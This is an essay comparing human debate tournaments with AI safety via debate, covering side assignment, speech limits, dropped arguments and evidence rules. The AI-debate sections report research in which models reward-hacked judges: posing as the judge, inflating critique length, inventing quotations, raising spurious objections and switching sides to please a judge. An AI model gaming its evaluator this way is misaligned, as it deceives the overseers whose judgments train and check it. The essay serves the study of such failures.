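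Differences between groups of speakers are harder to interpret. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 13 European championships and one world championship. On a scale from 50 to 100, men averaged 1.2 points more per round than women. The men had more experience, and each extra year was associated with about 1.8 more points, but Pierson estimated that experience explained only part of the gap.

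Pierson also looked for bias among the judges. She could not show that any individual judge was biased, partly because she had too few scores for each. But among the 17 judges who worked at both the European and world championships in 2013, those who scored men relatively highly at one tended to do so at the other. Pierson thought judges' preferences might account for some of the gap, but stressed that the evidence for this was far weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

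On nine motions related to gender, women scored 0.6 points higher than in the tournament as a whole. They may have known more about these subjects and given better speeches, or judges may have given them more credit for the same arguments. It is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right, because there is no independent record of how good the speeches were, and WUDC says there is "no metaphysical truth" about what an 82-point speech looks like.

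Pierson suggested an experiment that varies the speaker's gender but keeps the speech the same. This could expose bias even when the motion has no right answer, but it couldn't show that unbiased judges were good at finding the truth. If the motion had a known answer, researchers could test both by checking whether judges miss the truth more often when a woman defends it.

### Facts that someone could check

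Much of what debaters say about a motion is true or false, so saying that the motion has no right answer overstates the problem. For the freedom of movement motion, Schwardmann and colleagues used the statement that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 Eurobarometer survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Anyone with the survey can check this, but the students and judges in the room could not.

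Shengwu Li thinks debate organisers should supply some facts themselves. In the Monash Debating Review, he imagines a debate about legalising kidney sales in which one side says donating is almost free of risk and the other says it is dangerous. Neither side can prove its claim, and even a team that knows the medical studies can't count on the judge to believe them. Li would show everyone a slide beforehand stating that 0.03% of donors die during surgery and that the rest live as long as other people. Steve Llano argues against such slides in the same issue. He thinks a reasonable person wouldn't trust a few lines without a source, and that working out which facts matter is part of the game. Llano may be right about what makes debating enjoyable, but the slide is clearly better than made-up numbers for finding out whether to legalise kidney sales.

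Researchers could also study tournament judging by recording many debates, checking every factual claim afterwards, and seeing whether the winning teams made fewer false ones. The results would be useful for showing whether judges reward factual accuracy, but they would not show whether the verdicts were correct. A team can mislead a judge using only true statements, or get several figures wrong while arguing the better side of the motion.

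Some American judges have gone further and treated the whole resolution as a claim to test. David Zarefsky, a scholar of argumentation, developed this "hypothesis-testing" approach to policy debate in the 1970s. The judge starts by presuming that the resolution is false, much as a scientist starts with a null hypothesis, and the affirmative team has to show that it is probably true. The affirmative team's plan is only an example of the resolution. The negative team may raise mutually inconsistent objections, because one good objection is enough to defeat a hypothesis. Irving and colleagues have a similar rule, which lets a debater win by exposing a single flaw.

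Hypothesis-testing was one of several competing schools of judging. Another had the judge act as a legislator choosing between policies. Some college tournaments asked judges to describe their approach in a one-page statement so that teams knew what to expect.

A hypothesis-testing judge's goal is much closer to that of an AI debate judge, but the verdict is no easier to check than other tournament verdicts. The judge rules on the resolution, and a team's skill matters only because it affects how thoroughly the resolution is tested. But the judge still has only the arguments from that round to go on. Two such judges might hear the same resolution debated on the same afternoon and reach opposite conclusions. If the resolution can be true or false, one of them must be wrong, and nobody could say which.

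Outside experiments, AI debate must also handle questions that have no answer key. Irving and colleagues' example of where to go on vacation is one, and people ask AI systems about immigration policy as well as physics. Researchers can experiment on questions with known answers, such as questions about short stories, but they then have to argue that their findings carry over to questions without known answers.

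When a question depends on values, AI developers might learn something from the tournament rule that judges should not apply their own. Suppose two AI debaters argue about freedom of movement before a judge who cares only about wages. If the judge applies that standard when neither debater has defended it, training will reward the debaters for discovering what the judge cares about and appealing to it. Under the tournament rule, a debater who relied on wages would have to argue that they matter most, and the opponent could respond.

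## What assigned sides and prizes did to debaters at four tournaments

The freedom of movement motion was one of 19 in a field experiment by Schwardmann and colleagues on whether debaters come to believe the side they have to argue. They studied four British Parliamentary tournaments, in Munich and Rotterdam in spring 2019 and in Amsterdam and London between late 2020 and early 2021, when the pandemic had moved debating online. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys.

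Outside tournaments, it is hard to tell whether arguing for something makes people believe it, because people usually argue for what they already believe. Tournament organisers assign sides at random, so students assigned to support a motion start with the same opinions, on average, as those assigned to oppose it. Any later difference between the two groups' opinions must come from the assignment. The students know that the draw is random, so they have no reason to take their side as a hint about who is right.

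The researchers sponsored the tournaments, and the organisers let them add a survey of up to five minutes between the preparation time and the first speech. Debaters filled in another straight after the debate, before the judges announced the ranking. They had also answered a longer one at the start of the tournament, before they knew any of the motions.

### Paying debaters to be accurate

The surveys before and after each debate covered three things:

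- Facts: debaters estimated the probability that a statement was true, where its truth would help one side. The statement about British views of the Schengen Area was one of these.
- Confidence: debaters estimated the probability that the supporting side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out their own debate kept their opinion of their own ability out of the answer.
- Charities: debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a group that campaigns for EU citizens' freedom to move.

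Debaters might have defended their side on paper without believing it, so the researchers paid for accurate answers to the first two. A debater who put the probability at *r* per cent won a cash prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. Saying 70% gives her a 79% chance of the prize, while exaggerating to 90% lowers her chance to 75%. The prize was €30 at the first two tournaments and either €5 or €50 at the online ones.

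### How far beliefs moved

At the start of the tournaments, the two sides had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to support a motion gave answers 7.2 percentage points more favourable to it than debaters assigned to oppose it.

| Gap between supporters and opponents | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
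| Confidence | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charities, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps (not statistically significant) | 0.2 steps |

The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points beforehand. The gap therefore rose by about one point, and none of the changes during the debates was statistically significant.

These shifts are modest compared with those found in the laboratory. Schwardmann and colleagues looked at seven laboratory studies and found that the average effect at the tournaments was only 21% of the average in those studies. In one of the studies, people who argued against the defendant in a fictitious trial predicted that a judge would award $14,527 more than people who argued for the defendant did. The charity question pulls the tournament average down, but the effects on facts and confidence were also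 small by laboratory standards, at about a quarter of a standard deviation each. The researchers suspect that journals prefer to publish large effects and that laboratory researchers choose topics on which opinions move easily. The topic mattered at the tournaments too. For a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the gap on the facts was more than three times the average.

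The gaps did not close after debaters spent an hour hearing the other side. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a change if the debates had halved the gap on the facts, so a large reduction is unlikely, though a small one is possible. The debaters had been listening, since the average number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 online. When they answered factual questions again on the second day, 80% of the post-debate gap remained, even though they had argued about at least one other subject in between.

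Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. The gap on the facts was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this could have been chance. If debaters had been exaggerating out of loyalty to their side, the larger prize should have led more of them to stop.

All these prizes were for accuracy. The experiment didn't vary what debaters stood to gain by winning, so it can't show whether hoping to win changed their beliefs or whether having a side to prepare was enough. Preparation seems to explain some of the effect. On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap on the facts, 44% on confidence and 58% on charities.

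Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating had a smaller gap on the facts than the others (4.1 points compared with 10.0), but a similar gap on confidence (6.2 points compared with 5.8). The smaller gap on the facts may not be the result of experience, since people who are less prone to the bias may stay in debating for longer.

The judges knew about the bias. Judges at the online tournaments predicted gaps of 10.5 points for the facts and 7.7 for confidence. The actual gaps there were 7.8 and 7.2.

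### Whether believing your side helps

Debaters whose beliefs fit their side received slightly higher speaker scores, even when judged by the beliefs they had reported at the start of the tournament. Since the draw decided whose initial beliefs would fit, the higher scores can't simply mean that better debaters are more easily persuaded by their own arguments.

The effect was small and significant only at the 10% level, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it "only indicative". Even if it is real, it doesn't show that the judges rewarded truth. The correct answers to the factual questions favoured the supporting side about 47% of the time, so a debater whose beliefs matched her side was often wrong. A judge who responds to conviction will reward a sincere debater just as much when she is wrong as when she is right.

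### The dispute over arguing both sides

American colleges argued about the dangers of assigned sides long before anyone measured their effects at tournaments. The national college topic for 1954–55 was whether the United States should recognise the communist government of China. The Harvard Crimson's *Debating Danger* (1954) noted that debaters traditionally argued either side of any topic. Some schools, however, refused to debate this one. Time magazine reported that four state teachers colleges in Nebraska had banned it, and that one college president did not want students to "spend half their time arguing the Communist side". The military academies at West Point and Annapolis also refused.

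Greene and Hicks report in *Debating Conviction* that some critics feared speaking for recognition would make students more open to communist propaganda. The tournament experiment suggests that this fear had some basis, although the effect was small and the students would have spent half their time arguing against recognition.

The dispute continued after the China topic. Richard Murphy objected that a public statement is a public commitment, so students should not argue for things they don't believe. Dennis Day defended the practice in 1966. He thought people with too much conviction were the real threat to democracy, and that students who had to argue against their own beliefs would be less likely to become fanatics.

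The experiment also offers Day some support. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the supporting side gave answers to factual questions that were 4.6 points more favourable to that side than other debaters' answers. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Political disagreement shrank, but the disagreement created by the draw did not. The researchers think this may be because many debaters had just argued against their own politics.

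### Debaters who choose their answers

Murphy wanted a rule that debaters should argue only for what they believe. Irving and colleagues hoped to get the same result from training. A debater in their game picks its own answer, so it can switch if it sees that its answer is wrong and will lose. Their argument depends on the debater knowing when it is lying. Tournament debaters can't switch sides, and they are slightly less likely to want to after 15 minutes of preparation.

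Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, see a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer isn't lying, and may be able to argue for it as well as the opponent argues for the right one.

How much self-persuasion matters depends on what exposes the falsehood. If Alice had sincerely believed that there were nine primes up to 20, she would still have had to say that 15 is prime. Her sincerity would have helped her only if the judge was looking for signs of discomfort, or if the argument never reached anything the judge could check. Arguments about tournament motions often never reach anything checkable, so self-persuasion is a bigger problem there than in a debate about primes.

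Letting debaters choose their side is also risky. Carro and colleagues recorded which side each of four language models favoured on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They then described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would probably prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched.

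All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had originally favoured, which resembles the tournament result. But the judge was another language model, and it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing. The debaters may have won with their own views because the judge already shared them. A different model, used to compare individual arguments, rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

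Language models also become more confident as they argue. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned sides to ten models in 60 debates on motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. The models' average estimate of their chances of winning rose from 72.9% after their opening speeches to 83.3% by the end. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chances were exactly 50%, their estimates still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Prasad and Nguyen asked models about their own chances, whereas Schwardmann and colleagues asked students at the tournaments about other people's debates. The findings are therefore not quite the same, because a model could overrate its own performance without rating its side as more likely to be right.

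### Most AI debate experiments assign sides too

In the theory of AI debate, debaters choose which answer to defend, while tournaments assign sides. The experiments are closer to tournaments in this respect. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The results therefore mostly show whether judges can spot a falsehood that a debater had to defend, and are less informative about whether debaters who could choose would learn to tell the truth.

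Assigning sides may also deprive the judge of useful evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance, and further rebuttals made no difference. In related experiments, reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the critic could agree with the solution, so an able critic's agreement was a reason to trust it. At a tournament, the judge learns nothing from a student's support for the motion, because the student was assigned that side.

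Rewards can effectively assign a debater a side even when the instructions leave it free to choose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve difficult maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the team instructed the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any correct solution. But the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved like a critic instructed to attack.

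In a comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa wrote that he has noticed a similar eagerness to agree in AI debaters. He is wary of training them to be more aggressive, because the aggression might spread to their other behaviour. In the same exchange, Ethan Elasky pointed out that conceding makes no sense for a debater unless the rules reward it. Tournament rules generally don't reward conceding.

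### What judges reward in the long run

Elasky, like Africa, thinks tournaments are more useful as a source of warnings than of rules. Africa gives the example of parliamentary debaters, who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" and speak very quickly because judges reward them for it. Elasky was a highly ranked high school debater in Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one American format. He thinks Lincoln-Douglas and policy debate have faced the most pressure to win and have "degenerated" as a result. The speech times and the two sides are still fixed, but debaters often don't argue about the resolution at all.

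Competition could produce this without anyone intending it. A team gains an advantage by arguing about something its opponents haven't prepared for, and if judges accept the tactic, other teams will copy it. Neither Africa nor Elasky offers data on how common these habits are, but both describe a process that researchers have since observed in AI training.

The DeepMind team saw it most clearly when the model had no critic. The model learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse.

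Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. The team solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, even a critic under a word limit invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

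Other teams have found the same mix of benefits and problems. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), training made models' solutions more accurate, but their critics learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and kept the one the judge preferred. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer convinced the judge more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this, although ten questions is a very small test.

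The analogy with tournaments therefore holds in one important respect. People or machines that compete for a judge's approval for long enough find out what the judge likes apart from the truth. In the DeepMind experiments, what the model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than what it learned about mathematics. The researchers suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on every question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A British Parliamentary debater has a similar reason to practise technique. She can read widely, but she learns the motion only 15 minutes before the debate, and a phrase that impresses judges can be useful for any motion.

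### A tournament season and a training run

The comparison is less useful for predicting how bad the problem will get, because AI developers can test for it on questions with known answers. The DeepMind team could see that the judge's approval was rising while accuracy fell, and could change the rules until the two moved together. Tournament organisers have no measure of accuracy to compare with their judges' scores. Developers lose this advantage on questions without known answers, where the DeepMind team warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

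Tournament judges also change along with the debaters. Many of them used to compete, and the people who choose the motions have often won major championships or judged their final rounds. Debaters who win with a phrase one year can come to see it as a mark of good debating, and reward it when they later judge. In AI debate training, the judge usually stays fixed while the debaters improve, so it can't pick up their tastes this way. But the debaters can keep searching for weaknesses in a judge that isn't updated to correct them.

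Students debate for reasons besides winning. Elasky found policy debate much more fun than debating in front of lay judges, and some of the habits he describes may have spread because students enjoy them. Greene and Hicks discuss teams that refuse to argue for the resolution in order to challenge the way policy debate treats black students. They are unsure whether this activism breaks the convention of arguing both sides or is a competitive tactic. A critic that makes up quotations during training has no comparable motive, so its behaviour is much clearer evidence of what the judge rewards.

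Self-play gives a model an opponent that knows the same tricks and can learn to answer them, which a student at a tournament often lacks. To test this, the DeepMind team played versions of the model from different stages of training against each other. Both the solver and the critic improved at first and then levelled off, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies. Self-play doesn't protect against a trick that works on the judge whatever the opponent says. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found a gap between what game theory guarantees for prover-estimator debate and what their trained agents learned to do.

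Africa expects intense training to make AI debates look very different from human ones. If so, the buzzwords and fast speech of tournaments may be little help in predicting which weaknesses AI debaters will find. He also doubts that borrowing more tournament rules would help, because giving the debaters different roles makes the game harder to analyse and may weaken the benefits of self-play. The former policy debater who wrote the original post draws the opposite lesson from the same failures, which is that the rules often need further refining when players learn to game them.

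## Speech limits, dropped arguments and quoted evidence in a policy debate round

Policy debaters often read aloud at about 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of conversation, a practice called "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading"). *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former policy debater, describes spreading as a normal way of gaming the time limits and raises the question of whether AI systems would do something similar if developers limited the length of their speeches. Speaking fast helps in a policy round because of how judges treat unanswered arguments.

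### A round on national health insurance

Suppose two high school teams are debating the 2026–27 resolution on national health insurance. Rostrum (2026), the magazine of the National Speech & Debate Association, introduces the topic with the medical debt and worse health that uninsured people risk. The first affirmative speaker might start with the same harms, propose a public plan that covers everyone, and read quotations from researchers who think it would help. The first negative speaker objects that the plan would cost too much and force rural hospitals to close, and proposes larger subsidies for private insurance instead. The second affirmative speaker defends the plan and adds that people could change jobs without losing their coverage. The second negative speaker then develops her team's objections.

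After each of these constructive speeches, the speaker answers an opponent's questions for three minutes. The questioner is usually the opponent who has longer to wait before speaking, so that their partner can prepare. Four rebuttals follow, in which nobody may introduce a new argument.

| Speech | Minutes | Words at 300 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | 2,400 |
| First negative constructive | 8 | 2,400 |
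| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | 2,400 |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | 2,400 |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 | 1,500 |
| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 1,500 |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | 1,500 |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | 1,500 |

The affirmative team has to prove its case, so it gets to speak last. To allow this, the sides swap order after the constructive speeches, which gives the negative team two speeches in a row. Its members can divide the work, with one developing the objection about cost and the other the objection about hospitals.

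Those two speeches contain 3,900 words, and the first affirmative rebuttal has 1,500 words to answer them. The speaker can use some of her team's preparation time to decide what to say, but this doesn't lengthen her speech. College teams have nine-minute constructives and six-minute rebuttals, so the same speaker has 1,800 words to answer 4,500.

The ratio would be the same if everyone spoke slowly, but a speaker at 150 words a minute would have only 750 words to answer a fast team's 3,900. One fast team therefore puts pressure on the others to speed up.

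### Dropped arguments

Debaters call an argument "dropped" if the other side doesn't answer it, and tournament judges usually treat it as conceded. The National Speech & Debate Association's six rules for policy debate cover matters such as the order of speeches and the use of laptops but don't mention dropped arguments. Judges apply the convention themselves, and it fits with their duty to leave their own opinions out of the decision, since a judge who supplied a reply the debaters missed would be helping one team.

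An example with invented numbers illustrates how the convention affects the first affirmative rebuttal. Suppose the negative team has used its 3,900 words to make 26 arguments of 150 words each, and a good answer to any of them takes 100 words. The affirmative speaker can answer 15 and must drop the other 11. In the next speech, her opponents can spend all five minutes on whichever of those 11 suits them best. Her partner speaks last, but the judge should ignore any answer he gives to that argument because it will be new.

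Now suppose the negative team cuts each argument to 100 words, so it can make 39. The shorter arguments are probably worse, but the speaker can still answer only 15, so she drops 24. The negative team loses nothing by making the extra arguments, and any of them may win the round.

If ten of the arguments depend on the claim that the plan would raise taxes, the affirmative speaker can answer them together by disputing that claim. A judge can also decide that a dropped argument was too trivial to matter. People who defend fast speaking say that it allows more detailed debates, while its critics say that it produces many poor arguments instead of a few good ones. Some leagues discourage fast speaking by recruiting judges from outside debate, who object when they can't follow a speech. According to The 3NR's *How to Never Clip Cards* (2014), a guide from a debate website, too many experienced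 judges tolerate incomprehensible speeches because they are afraid to admit that they can't keep up.

A debater's silence can be good evidence that the opponent is right, but only if the debater had the chance to reply. Bob had that chance in the game with the photograph of a cat, where he could have revealed the disputed pixel. The first affirmative speaker in a policy round has no words to spare, so when she says nothing about 11 arguments, the judge can't tell whether she lacked answers or didn't have time to give them.

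### Why one flaw is enough in AI debate

Under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, which reverses the incentive to make as many arguments as possible. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the opponent can demonstrate. A debater who makes three arguments has a 14% chance of including at least one such flaw, and a debater who makes 26 has a 74% chance.

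A rule that one refuted argument loses the debate would be a strange way to decide a policy round. If the affirmative team refutes the negative's point about rural hospitals, the plan may still cost too much, and a judge who ignored the cost would be throwing away a good objection because of a bad one. Irving and colleagues would have judges of AI debates follow a similar rule and punish a misleading statement once the other debater has exposed it, even if the original question then goes unanswered. That makes sense in training, where the developers want to discourage misleading arguments and can run another debate on the same question. But the verdict would be little help to a judge who needs to know whether to support national health insurance.

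### A whole case or one branch of the tree

Ethan Elasky, the former Lincoln-Douglas debater, described another difference in his reply under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. Tournament debaters have to make their entire argument in the constructive speeches, while debaters in the theoretical versions of AI debate explore a tree of arguments that may be far too large to write out. Elasky thinks people who expect their tournament experience to carry over have to change their thinking a lot to accept this, and says he did so only recently himself.

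Irving and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has a single logical step to check. If that step is sound, Alice can't move on to another lemma, because she said this was the first mistake.

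A policy debater who had to present the whole 2,000-page proof would need to read it aloud. At 400 words a page, this would take about 44 hours, even at 300 words a minute. The judge in Irving and colleagues' example doesn't have to hear the whole proof, but may not know most of the words in the disputed step. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a step that looked logical but wasn't.

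Elasky cites a comment by Beth Barnes, one of the researchers on OpenAI's physics debates, that requiring debaters to write everything out restricts debate to a class of problems that complexity theorists call MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, writes out one argument that a statement is true, and Arthur, who has limited time but may make random choices, checks it. If the statement is true, some argument must persuade Arthur at least two-thirds of the time, and if it is false, no argument may persuade him more than a third of the time.

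MA includes every problem in NP, but theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems that a debate can solve by following one branch at a time. For example, counting the primes of up to 100 binary digits means going through about 10³⁰ numbers, and an eight-minute speech at one word per number would cover 2,400 of them. Alice and Bob can narrow their dispute to a single number by splitting the range in half about 100 times.

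Despite its theoretical advantage, following one branch may not be the best method for every question. A judge deciding on national health insurance has to weigh better access to doctors against higher taxes and much else. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the judge only has to add up the considerations, but they weren't sure it would work when the considerations combine in more complicated ways. A tournament judge at least hears the benefits and drawbacks in one sitting.

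Barnes also thought that researchers might at first use debates with complete written arguments in practice. Several of the training experiments have done this, with one model writing out a full solution and another criticising it. Tournament experience is more relevant to those experiments than to the theory.

### The advantage of speaking last

The former policy debater's post was prompted by one of these experiments, in which critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn. The experiment was part of a research programme in the winter of 2026. The post recommends banning new arguments in rebuttals and giving the last speech to the side that has to prove its case.

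Irving and colleagues found that the player who moves second, and therefore last, has an advantage in their game with handwritten digits. In a game like this, the second player can ignore the first player's moves and follow any plan that would have won from the first position. The size of the advantage depended heavily on whether the liar had to name a digit at the start.

| Game | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves last |
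|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, no commitment | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, with commitment | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, no commitment | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, with commitment | 87.4% | 90.4% |

When the liar did not have to commit to a digit early, moving last raised the honest player's win rate by 14 to 17 percentage points. With commitment, the gain was only about three points, although there was less room for improvement. This gives some support to the idea behind the policy rule, that debaters should state their positions early. But a ban on new arguments is much stricter than this commitment, because the liar committed only to a digit and could still reveal any pixel at the end.

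The ban also works only if the judge can recognise a new argument. A debater in the last speech will describe her point as a development of something her partner said an hour ago, and the judge has only handwritten notes or a laptop file to check this against. British Parliamentary debate has a similar ban, but the judges at the Hobart and William Smith round robin still tended to favour the team that spoke last. Elasky says human debaters save arguments for the last speech, so he doesn't think tournaments have solved the problem.

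Even a judge who enforced the ban on new arguments perfectly would sometimes have to ignore a true one. If the second affirmative speaker realises during the final rebuttal that the negative team's cost estimate is out by a factor of ten, the judge must disregard the correction. This is fair to the negative team, which has no chance to respond, but it makes the verdict less accurate.

Elasky's replies contain three other remedies. One, which he takes from the OpenAI researchers, lets either debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. If both want the extra round, one of them is chosen at random to give up the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a debater must give up 0.1 points for an extra round. Bob uses his last turn to make a false claim that cuts Alice's chance of winning from 80% to 40%. If she expects a reply to restore her chance to 80%, she should give up the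 0.1 points, because the reply is worth 0.4 points to her. She wouldn't do so to correct a claim that had barely affected the judge. The advantage over a ban is that the judge hears both the late argument and the answer to it. The difficulty is deciding how many points to require, since a lie would go unanswered if the number were too high and debates would drag on if it were too low.

Another remedy, close to the tournament rule, is that each side must set out its complete case in its first speech, and later arguments must respond directly to something new. A critic then couldn't wait until the end to point out a bad step that had been there from the beginning. Elasky suggests instructing or training the judge to enforce this, which should be easier than at a tournament because an AI judge has a full transcript.

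Elasky also suggests letting the debaters speak simultaneously, so that neither sees the other's speech before writing its own. Irving and colleagues had the same idea but warned that such games may be noisier or harder to learn. Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of knowing what the other side has just said, but both debaters can still save their best arguments for the last round.

Irving and colleagues offered two more solutions that would be awkward at a tournament. The debaters could hold the debate twice, swapping the order, and the judge could decide who did better overall, but the judge would then have to absorb twice as much material. Or the debater with the worse position could receive extra points, as the second player does in Go, though it isn't clear how to get sufficiently precise scores from judges. They also proposed asking judges for their opinion after each statement.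 If the judge is still changing sides with every speech when the debate ends, it has stopped too early. Tournament organisers could run the same test, but they would still have to name a winner when a debate failed it.

### What a limit does to an AI debate

Researchers may also restrict the number of rounds in an AI debate or the length of each statement. The judge's attention is limited too. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this could be enough, much as a novice can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score. But they suspect that people would make more mistakes when judging this way.

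They also wanted to keep statements short for safety. A very capable AI system might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so the other debater would have time to point out the attempt.

Speech limits affect policy debate and AI safety via debate differently because the two treat unanswered points differently. In the debate about primes up to 20, Bob lost nothing by ignoring Alice's count for 1–10, but the judge in a policy round might have treated that count as conceded. The time limit in a policy round leaves some arguments unanswered, and the convention about dropped arguments then gives the other team credit for them.

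A tight limit can still ruin an AI debate by ending it before the judge has something simple to check. If Alice and Bob had stopped after two splits, the judge would have had to decide whether there are two or three primes from 11 to 15. That is easy, but in a debate about 10³⁰ numbers, the corresponding range would be too large for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues would let Alice say that a question can't be settled within, for example, 100 steps. Bob would then have 100 steps to prove her wrong. A policy debater has no such option, because the judge must pick a winner even if they think an hour was too short to decide about health insurance.

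Limits on length also encourage compression. The post on debate protocols raises the question of whether AI debaters with a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces into which language models divide text, would develop an efficient but inhuman language. Policy debaters already use such a language. The 3NR reports that students shorten "civil-military relations" to "c m r" when they read quotations aloud, and that some read only selected strings of words that don't form sentences. They can do this because opponents and judges often have the written text in front of them.

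### Evidence on a card

Debaters call a quotation and its label a "card" because they used to keep them on index cards. To "cut" a card, a student or coach copies a passage, usually one to five paragraphs, from a book or article and adds the citation. They write a "tag" above it, a sentence or two in their own words about what the passage shows. The student then highlights the words to read aloud.

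Suppose an economist called Lopez wrote in 2025: "A national plan would cut administrative costs. It would not cut total spending unless Congress also capped hospital prices." A student tags the passage "National insurance saves money" and highlights the first sentence. In the round, she reads the tag, the citation "Lopez 2025" and the highlighted sentence, which takes about three seconds.

The National Speech & Debate Association requires her to leave the second sentence in the document. Debaters may skip words when reading aloud, but they must keep those words in the text instead of replacing them with an ellipsis, so that opponents and the judge can see what was skipped. On request, she must supply a full citation, including the author's qualifications, along with the original source or the relevant pages. If she uses a computer, she must promptly provide a copy of any evidence she reads.

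Misusing the card can cost her the round or her place in the tournament, and in severe cases the association can revoke her membership. The usual penalties are:

| What the student does | Name of the violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes "not" from the second sentence | Distortion | Loss of the round and disqualification |
| Can't or won't produce the original when asked | Non-existent evidence | Loss, and disqualification unless she produces it soon afterwards |
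| Claims to have read all the highlighted words but skipped some | Clipping | Loss and no speaker points |
| Presents a view that Lopez mentions only to reject as Lopez's own | Straw argument | Loss and no speaker points |
| Doesn't give the author or year aloud | Citation violation | Up to the judge |

None of these rules stops the student from reading only the first sentence. Her opponents have to notice the second one in the document and use some of their speaking time to read it out. If they don't, the judge may accept that national insurance saves money because nobody disputed it.

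### Accusing an opponent

A team that suspects distortion, clipping or non-existent evidence can make a formal allegation. The judge then stops the round, examines the evidence and decides whether there was a violation. The accused team loses the round if there was one, and otherwise the accusers lose it.

This discourages frivolous accusations, but it also affects serious ones. A team that expects a 70% chance of winning on the arguments should make an allegation only if it is more than 70% sure that the judge will agree. A team that expects only a 20% chance should make one with much weaker proof. Teams can also question evidence informally. The round then continues, and the judge treats the complaint like any other argument.

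In one of the association's hypothetical examples, a team says that its opponents removed the word "not" from a quotation, but it doesn't have a copy of the original. According to the association, this isn't a legitimate challenge, because the accusing team must produce the source itself. If it has made the allegation formally, it loses the round even though it may be right.

The accusers would do better to ask for the original first, since their opponents have to provide it. But the association accepts a page from a commercial handbook, a debate camp's evidence packet or a shared online collection as the "original". If the person who prepared the handbook left out the "not", the quotation will match it. The students remain responsible for the accuracy of what they read, but someone would have to find Lopez's article to catch the error. *The Growing Need for Evidence Ethics in Debate*, a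 blog post from the debating community, says that debaters rarely have explicit proof of this kind. A coach can still allege distortion after the round, but has only 20 minutes to notify the tournament officials.

Clipping is hard to judge for a different reason. The 3NR's guide reports that when its writer tried reading along with students' documents as they spoke, every student did something that somebody would classify as clipping. Some skipped a few words, and others slurred several lines or stopped early without marking the place. The guide also describes students who highlight a passage in two colours, hoping the judge will later read more of it than they themselves read aloud.

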